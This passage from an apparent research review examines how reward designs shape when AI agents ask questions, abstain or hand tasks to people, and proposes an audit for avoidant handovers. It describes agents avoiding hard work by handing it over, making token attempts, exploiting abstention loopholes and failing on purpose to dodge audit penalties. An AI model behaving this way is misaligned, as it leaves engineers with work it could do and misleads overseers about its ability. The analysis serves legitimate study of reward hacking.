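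A drop of this size can reverse a decision about when to defer. Suppose a model has a 68% chance of being right on a case, and the person's time is worth 0.05 points. If the person is right 75% of the time, deferring is worth 0.70 points, more than the model's 0.68. If the model's choices have skewed the mixture of cases the person receives, and the person is now right 65% of the time, deferring is worth only 0.60. The developer wouldn't notice this if the 75% came from an earlier test with an even mixture.

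The cause is less certain than the effect. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expect a mix of answers and doubt themselves after many identical ones, as students do when the right answer is "B" five times in a row. In the skewed groups, people were more likely to be wrong when they switched answers after a longer run of one answer, but this analysis was exploratory. Tiredness is an unlikely cause, since accuracy stayed level throughout the session.

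The participants weren't experts, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. An engineer who can run tests after each fix would probably rely less on expectations about the next bug. Deferral can also help the person. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hemmer and colleagues in which people felt more capable and satisfied working on cases a model had deferred than on random ones. But an agent that avoids hard tasks gives people a different mix of tasks from one that follows the break-even rule, so a developer should measure the person's success on the tasks the trained agent hands over.

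### Complaints about agents in use

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents and language models, many of them about coding. They used a language model to search the posts for cases in which an agent had done delegated work in a way its user didn't expect, and found 6,623. In 4.5% of these, the agent had stopped before the task was complete. In another 1.2%, it had asked for permission or input that the user thought unnecessary. In 4.2%, it had made the opposite error and taken a consequential step without asking, and in 15.4%, it had kept running without making progress.

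These are shares of complaints, and people post about what annoys or surprises them, so the shares don't measure how often agents stop early. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found almost no relationship between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many of those users had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03 across 23 kinds of failure).

Even exact counts wouldn't separate avoidance from sensible caution. When a user complains that an agent gave up on the invoice bug, readers can't tell from the post whether the agent was twenty minutes from a fix or about to break the billing system. Some avoidance also produces no complaint, because a user who believes the bug was too hard for the agent will just fix it.

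A developer's own records of how often its agent stops to ask would have the same gap. They could show that the agent asks more on complex tasks, but a cautious agent and an avoidant one would both do that. To tell them apart, the developer would have to rerun some tasks with the option to stop disabled, as in the test suggested earlier for customer-service agents.

### Responsibility after a late handover

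When an agent hands work to a person, it also hands over responsibility, even though it has no interest in escaping blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The term compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

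One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They stalled the aircraft and never recovered. The pilots made serious errors, but the automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying and then returned control when the plane was especially hard to fly.

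An agent can put an engineer in a similar position. Suppose it works on the invoice bug for three hours, changes a dozen files and then asks the engineer to approve the patch or take over. The engineer has a few minutes to understand the work, but if the patch later charges customers twice, the engineer will be on record as having approved it. Incomplete handover notes, like those Chen and colleagues found, make the engineer's position worse.

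Bartling and Fischbacher's results suggest that observers will mostly blame whoever decided last. This was fairly reasonable in their game, because B knew everything A knew and could freely choose the fair division. The engineer makes the final decision without the same knowledge or control, which makes the position a crumple zone. No version of the game had a machine pass a decision to a person, so the results don't show how observers would divide the blame between an engineer and the agent's developer.

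### Whether handing over too much is the safer error

A developer who is unsure how much to reward asking might prefer to reward it too much, since a person then stays in charge. The users Mittal and colleagues surveyed would probably agree. On a scale of seriousness from 1 to 5, they rated needless requests for permission or input at 1.93 and stopping early at 2.35, both significantly below the other failures, such as bypassing a security control (4.24). They also thought that consequential steps taken without asking were both serious and hard to notice. When an agent stops to ask needlessly, the user can easily see the error and tell it to continue.

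However, each kind of failure had only 14 to 17 raters, and they judged short descriptions of single incidents. One needless question is a small annoyance, but the ratings don't show how serious people would find fifty a day. The ratings also may not reflect how much work a failure causes. One participant threw away all the agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, then rated the failure only slightly serious.

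The usual reply is that people who receive too many requests stop checking them, which leaves them with control in name only. There is good evidence for a related problem. Pesenti and colleagues review research showing that people doing visual searches miss more targets when targets are rare. Researchers have found this in laboratory tasks, in simulated airport screening with trained staff and in real breast-cancer screening. Someone who approves a long series of harmless requests may similarly miss a dangerous one.

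In Pesenti and colleagues' own experiment, by contrast, participants were more accurate on the rare kind of galaxy. But they had to sort every image rather than search for a small detail that most images lacked. Reviewing an agent's requests for a hidden mistake seems more like airport screening, though that comparison is a judgment. The experiment also gave every participant the same number of images, so it didn't test overload.

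The reply can be right even if people remain fairly attentive. Suppose an agent makes ten bad requests a week and the engineer catches 90% of them, so one gets through. Now suppose the agent asks about everything, which adds 90 harmless requests. The engineer has to work faster and catches only 60% of the bad ones, so four get through. If the engineer's attention had stayed the same, the extra requests would only have taken up time. The answer therefore depends on how quickly attention falls as requests increase, and none of these studies measured that for people who supervise agents.

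The argument about careless approval also applies less to whole tasks. An engineer can approve a patch with one click but can't fix a bug that way, so a task the agent hands over to avoid hard work is more likely to wait in a queue than to be approved carelessly. The harm comes from delay and lost hours. If the agent could have fixed nine of the ten bugs in the queue, the engineer also takes longer to reach the one that it couldn't fix.

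## Reward designs meant to pay for useful questions only

A fixed reward for asking is the same whether the question helps the agent finish the task or lets it avoid the task. Some researchers have tried to tie the reward to something that separates these cases, such as the person's time, the agent's ability or the content of the question. Others have removed the decision to stop from training. Most of their tests cover "I don't know" answers or handovers of single predictions, so they give only partial evidence of how well the designs would work for agents on long tasks.

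### Charging for the person's time

The most direct change is to make *a* negative, so that asking loses points. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's experiment, models asked almost no needless questions when each clarifying question lost them 0.1 points, though one run in five ended with the model asking too few. But a fixed penalty is the same whether the engineer is idle or has nine bugs waiting.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a charge for expert review that rises as the queue grows. A language model answers every query, and a rule outside the model either accepts the answer or sends the query to experts, who are assumed to be always right. The rule compares the expected loss from accepting the answer with the cost of review plus the total extra waiting that one more query would cause.

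Suppose that an accepted mistake loses 1 point, a review costs 0.2 points, each hour until the review is finished costs 0.02 points, and the expert needs two hours per query. With an empty queue, a handover costs 0.24 points in total, so it is worthwhile if the model's chance of being right is below 76%. With nine queries ahead, the new one takes 20 hours, the cost is 0.60 points and the threshold drops to 40%. (If more queries arrive later, they wait longer too, and the cost should be higher still.)

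The rule also has to learn how reliable the model is at each level of confidence. Saketos and colleagues measure confidence by how far several sampled answers agree. The rule can learn reliability only from reviewed queries, so it starts by assuming that the model is unreliable and hands over more queries at first than it does later. In a test with medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when the experts could finish each query before the next one arrived. When they were slower, queries piled up, and the rule had to account for the queue to keep its losses close to the minimum.

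In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) limit the number of handovers instead. Their system classifies images in sessions of 100 or 200, and for each image it either uses an AI classifier or hands over to a simulated person. The person gets slightly better at first and then worse as handovers accumulate. The system earns 1 point for each correct label, whether it came from the classifier or the person. Training adds a penalty that grows for as long as the expected number of handovers is outside a chosen range.

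Zhang and colleagues compared this system with four methods that treat the person's accuracy as constant, and averaged accuracy over every possible share of cases handed to the person. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes, their system averaged 74.0% and the best of the other methods 71.0%. On three other datasets, it led by between 0.9 and 1.5 points. Its lead grew as the person tired faster, from 0.8 points when the person's accuracy stayed high throughout a session to 5.0 points when it fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 images. The tests simulated the person with a formula, although one version followed real data in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings.

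Neither design distinguishes a long job from a short one. Under a cap of ten handovers a week, an agent could use all ten on the bugs that would take it the most effort, whether or not the engineer is any better at them. A five-hour bug would use up no more of the cap than a one-minute approval, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every handover as equally tiring. The lower end of their range also penalizes an agent until it hands over enough work, so in a week of easy bugs it rewards asking. A developer who wants to protect an engineer's time needs only the upper limit, preferably with a penalty for each minute the engineer spends.

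### Credit that depends on the agent's ability

To encourage an agent to hand over only what it can't do, the credit for asking could depend on whether it can do the task. GRPO offers a rough way to measure this because it already samples several responses to each prompt. Gao and colleagues use these samples to score "I don't know" answers. Correct answers earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1. An abstention earns 1 point if no response in the group is correct, and loses 1 otherwise. They apply this rule in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward, which gives nothing for abstaining. In the second, all of them use the new rule.

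These are the results on NaturalQuestions:

| Model | Reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ternary | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ability-dependent | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ternary | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ability-dependent | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

Both models answered more questions than they did under the ternary reward. The Llama model gave 13 more answers per 100 questions, and about 60% of the extra answers were right. The Qwen model gave 33.5 more, but only about 43% of those were right. If a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the new design improved the Llama model and made the Qwen model slightly worse.

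Most of the improvement seems to come from the first stage. When Gao and colleagues used the new rule alone from the start, the Llama model got 36.0% right and abstained on 50.0%, almost the same as with the ternary reward. This is because GRPO's normalization cancels the larger reward for abstaining in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, so the new rule pushes the model toward abstaining exactly as strongly as the ternary reward does.

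The rule also has a loophole. If all eight responses to a question abstain, none of them is correct, so each gets 1 point, the same as a correct answer. A model can therefore abstain on every question, including those it could answer, and average 1 point per response, while a model that always answers and is right 90% of the time averages only 0.8. GRPO limits the damage as long as the model sometimes tries to answer. One correct answer among seven abstentions changes the abstentions' rewards from 1 to −1, so training strongly reinforces the attempt. But if the model never tries, every response in the group gets the same reward, and training doesn't change its behavior.

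Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, make the adjustment gradual. They keep the ternary reward and GRPO's normalization, but add 1 − 2*p* to the normalized score of each abstention, where *p* is the share of attempts in the group that were correct. Each abstention therefore gains 1 if every attempt failed and loses 1 if every attempt succeeded. They add this term after normalization because changing the reward itself also moved the group's average. That made correct answers to hard questions count for less, and accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

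The results don't establish an improvement over the ternary reward. Pan and colleagues trained each model once, for 20 steps on 656 questions, and tested it on AbstentionBench, a collection of 31 question sets in which many questions have no proper answer. Their main measure combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. The Llama model trained with their method did better than the ternary version on 17 of the 31 sets. An adjustment 0.3 times as large gave worse results than either the full adjustment or none, which suggests that much of the variation between runs is noise.

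This adjustment gives no reward when all responses abstain, so a model can't earn full marks by staying silent. But it doesn't help a silent model start trying again, because *p* can't be calculated without attempts. The adjustment is also zero when *p* is 50%, so it strengthens the ternary reward's incentives without changing the break-even probability. Neither design accounts for how good the person is or how long they need. With agents, both designs would also have to measure ability from several complete attempts at a long task, and if the agent puts little effort into those attempts, it will seem less able than it is.

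### Credit only through the finished task

A developer can give questions no reward of their own, which avoids having to guess how useful each one is. The episode continues after the question, as in τ-bench, and the agent earns a reward only for finishing the task. For handing a task over to a person, the equivalent is learning to defer with a penalty for using that person's time.

The evidence for questions is fairly encouraging, since Acikgoz and colleagues got nearly the same success rate without rewarding each question directly. But an agent can use questions to get someone else to do its work. If it asks "Which line causes the wrong date?" and then "What should that line be?", the engineer has fixed the bug, but the agent types the patch and gets the full reward. A simulated user who knows the solution would make this especially easy. The developer can reduce the problem by subtracting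 reward for the time each answer takes and by giving the simulated user only the information a real user would have.

Another approach still gives some credit for a terminal question, but only if the agent has attempted the task first. In the version of the invoice bug with no penalty for failure and 0.5 points for a terminal question, this rule would lead the agent to start with the quick try. The quick try fixes 40% of such bugs, and those would no longer go to the engineer.

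The rule helps less with the rest. Suppose the careful try, which works 80% of the time and takes 0.35 points of effort, fixes every bug that the quick one fixes. It then also fixes two-thirds of the bugs that the quick one doesn't. After a failed quick try, the agent can make the careful one and ask only if that fails too, which earns an average of 0.67 + 0.17 − 0.35 = 0.48 points. Asking at once earns 0.50, so the agent asks. If the handover were valued correctly, asking at once would earn only 0.35 points and making the careful try first would earn 0.43, so the agent would make the careful try.

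If an agent must attempt a fix before asking a question, it could make a token attempt, such as changing a comment and submitting the patch. Requiring a minimum number of steps would mostly produce padding, such as reopening files the agent has already read. It would be better to require evidence that helps the engineer, for example a test that reproduces the fault or a list of causes the agent has ruled out. The developer would still have to check that evidence, and should run compulsory attempts on a copy of the system because some bugs are dangerous to work on.

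A simpler version would return the task to the agent once, with no new information. It would probably recover fewer tasks than Mohamadi and colleagues did by repeating each skipped puzzle up to 64 times, but it would take none of the person's time.

### Credit for what the question says

A grader can instead check whether the question identifies something missing from the task, as in the rewards used by Trinh and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues. The agent then gets no credit for asking just because a task is hard. However, the designers have to know what is missing, so they usually have to create the gaps themselves. The training set also needs complete tasks, on which every question loses points, so that the agent doesn't learn to expect a gap every time.

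A grader that doesn't know what information is missing can measure whether the answer changes what the agent does. In *InfoPO*, training compares the probability of the agent's actual next action given the user's reply with its probability when the words "No information found" replace the reply. A larger difference earns the question more credit, and this credit counts for more when the attempts in a group all have similar outcomes. Across several tests of multi-turn tasks, the method did 14–16% better than training with GRPO on outcomes. A vague question could also earn credit if a long reply happened to change the next action, although *InfoPO* reports that high credit was concentrated on turns that mattered for the task. An agent could still earn credit by asking for an order number that it could have looked up, since the reply would change its next action just as much. The stricter simulated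 user that Deng and colleagues built makes vague questions less rewarding but doesn't solve the problem of questions the agent could have answered itself.

OpenAI's proposal to reward agents for reporting broken tasks also depends on content, because a report is either true or false. Suppose a working patch earns 1 point and a failed one earns 0. If every report of a flaw earned 1 point unchecked, the agent would do best to report every task. Now suppose a true report earns 1 point and a false one loses 1 point. An agent with a 30% chance of fixing a sound task should then report a flaw only if it is at least 57% sure there is one, so being bad at the task is no longer enough reason to report.

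To check an agent's reports of flawed tasks during training, a developer could mix sound tasks with copies that contain a deliberate contradiction, as in ImpossibleBench, and require the agent to name the conflicting tests. The grader probably needs to look for the flaw in an untouched copy of the task, because the agent could otherwise break a test file and then report it. A person probably also needs to review a sample of the reports graded as false, because benchmarks contain accidental faults, and penalizing an agent for finding one would discourage the reports the developer wants.

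### Training confidence instead of abstention

The remaining designs for abstention don't reward stopping. Che and colleagues propose a remedy for collapse in which the model always answers in training and reports its confidence as a number *c* between 0 and 1. When people use the model, software outside it applies the threshold to *c*.

Che and colleagues train the model's reported confidence, *c*, with the Brier score, the squared difference between *c* and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The model earns 1 minus this score. If its chance of being right is 70%, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 points on average, while reporting either 0.5 or 0.9 earns 0.75. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if reporting the true probability, and only that, gives the best expected score.

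The Brier score alone has an odd weakness, because it rewards certainty of any kind. A model that is right 30% of the time and says so earns less than one that is never right and says so. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correct answers and prove that it must be worth more than 1 point to make improvement pay at every level of accuracy. They used 2 points in their experiments:

| Chance of being right, reported honestly | Brier part alone | With 2 points for a correct answer |
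|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 2.71 |

With the combined reward, a model that hides its ability loses points, unlike under the rule of Gao and colleagues.

In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had collapsed under the penalty rule, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The smaller model's confidence reading was at first so poor that the threshold would have withheld answers to more than half of a set of questions that the model got right over 90% of the time. Che and colleagues took that reading from a small component attached to the model's internal activity. They haven't tested confidence that a model states in words, which may track how committed it is to an answer more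 than whether the answer is right.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* completely separates learning to answer from deciding when to abstain, in a method called TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). During training, the model gets 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Afterwards, a separate estimator rates each answer, and the developer sets the threshold for abstaining. One estimator samples several answers and measures how closely they agree in meaning. Another is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

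The paper compares methods at the same coverage, because a model can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, TAPS with a probe had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower on average than models trained with ternary rewards, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B, where it was about 5 points, while TAPS did slightly worse on the other two. So the method is about as good as training with a ternary reward, and it lets the developer change the threshold later.

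The paper also reports that when the agreement-based estimator withheld the original, untrained models' answers, 84.6% of those answers would have been wrong. The figure was nearly the same, 84.3%, for the questions on which the models trained with the ternary reward abstained. These models had lower error rates mainly because training had made them better at answering, which an ordinary reward for accuracy can also do.

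This approach lets the developer raise or lower the handover threshold as the engineer's queue changes, without retraining the agent. The agent also gets no reward for stopping, so it has no reason to avoid hard tasks. That protection lasts only if the developer doesn't later reward the handovers that the threshold produces. If a low-confidence report ended the task with a safe score, the agent could learn to report low confidence.

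For agents, attempting every task to the end takes a lot of compute, so the estimator would have to work partway through, as the network that Davidov and colleagues trained does for written reasoning. Training for accuracy can also weaken the signals that the estimator depends on. On Llama, the methods that use the model's own confidence often became clearly worse, while the probe held up because the researchers refitted it after training. Like Chow's rule, a confidence threshold doesn't account for whether a clarifying question would help, so it suits only abstentions and handovers.

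### Raising the credit later

A developer who still wants the agent to learn when to stop can change when it receives credit. Bottman and Oblomkov propose a schedule called "Generous, then cut". Training first gives a large reward for successful attempts, so the model keeps trying and improves. Once its success rate is above the break-even probability of the intended reward, the developer switches to that reward. For an agent that asks questions, the developer would start with little or no credit for asking and introduce it later.

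They tested the schedule on their logic puzzles, where the safe option is an unchecked verdict rather than a question. On the harder version, the intended reward had a break-even probability of 72%, but only 66% of the model's attempts succeeded at the start. In the three runs described earlier that used this reward from the beginning, the share of honest attempts fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. They first trained another copy for 200 steps with a reward for valid proofs only, which raised its success rate to 77%. After they switched it to the intended reward, its share of honest attempts never fell below 67% in three runs and ended at 78–82%. On the easier version, a single run with the schedule also avoided the early fall.

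Real improvement in the first phase seems to matter. When Bottman and Oblomkov replaced that phase with a lottery that ignored whether attempts were valid, the model's success rate didn't rise. After the switch, its share of honest attempts fell to 29% before recovering to 83%.

The first phase can also discourage abstaining too much. In one test by Gao and colleagues, the whole first stage used the binary reward, and the model stopped saying "I don't know" completely. The second stage then had no abstentions to reinforce, so the model still abstained on 0% of questions at the end. An agent that gets no credit for asking in the first phase may likewise stop asking, so the training tasks should include some that it can finish only with an answer from the user. Rewarding attempts too heavily can also encourage them on the wrong tasks. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised the reward for finding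 bugs to about three times the break-even level, two code models called roughly half of all correct programs buggy.

The schedule makes collapse less likely, but it doesn't change what the final reward is based on, so a fixed credit for a terminal question still doesn't account for the person's time. If the tasks later become harder, the agent's average success rate can also drop below the break-even probability again.

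### A proposed audit of handovers

Each of these designs can fail without the reward showing it, so a developer needs a separate way to detect avoidance. The audit proposed here extends the test suggested earlier for customer-service agents. Its use of forced answers comes from Che and colleagues, and its use of handed-over cases to measure reliability comes from Saketos and colleagues.

The developer would randomly sample tasks that the agent handed over, restore each one to the moment of the handover in an isolated copy of the system, and have the agent continue without the option to hand over. An engineer has usually fixed the original bug by then, so the engineer's tests can grade the agent's patch. The developer would then compare the agent's success rate with a break-even probability based on the handover's actual value rather than the credit used in training.

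Suppose an agent hands over 1,000 bugs in three months, and the developer audits 200 of them. As before, the engineer fixes 95% of bugs and the time for each is worth 0.60 points, so a handover is worth 0.35. Continuing takes the agent 0.10 points of effort on average, and a failed patch carries no penalty because automatic tests catch it. Continuing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is above 45%. In the audit, the agent fixes 110 of the 200 bugs, or 55%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 48% and 62%, so the agent is handing over too much on average. (With a sample of 40, the same 55% would have been consistent with anything from about 40% to 70%.)

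An average can hide two different habits, so the developer should decide in advance how to divide the sample. Here the division is by when the agent stopped:

| When the agent handed over | Bugs audited | Fixed when forced to continue | Value of continuing | Value of the handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the first ten steps | 80 | 68 (85%) | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Later | 120 | 42 (35%) | 0.25 | 0.35 |

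The later handovers were justified on average. The early ones were mostly avoidance, and each lost 0.40 points compared with continuing. If the sample is representative, the agent handed over about 400 bugs early and could have fixed around 340 of them itself. Lowering the credit for asking at every step would also discourage the later handovers. The developer would do better to remove the credit only for stopping in the first ten steps, then repeat the audit to check whether the agent has started waiting until step eleven.

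The forced success rate may be too low if the agent has lost skills, so a good result is stronger evidence than a poor one. A comparison agent trained without credit for asking is useful here too. The audit also doesn't suit clarifying questions. An agent that has to continue without the shop owner's answer may pick the right date by luck, which wouldn't show that the question was unnecessary. The developer could instead run each task several times with the answer and several times without it, then weigh any gain in success against the time the person spends answering.

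Using the audit as a training signal can encourage the agent to fail on purpose. Suppose a forced success earns 1 point but brings a penalty of 1.5 points because it proves that the handover was avoidable. Fixing the bug then earns −0.5 points and failing earns 0, so the agent scores higher by failing. The developer can avoid this by keeping the penalty below the reward for success, or by leaving the audit out of the agent's reward and using it only to choose the credit for the next round of training.
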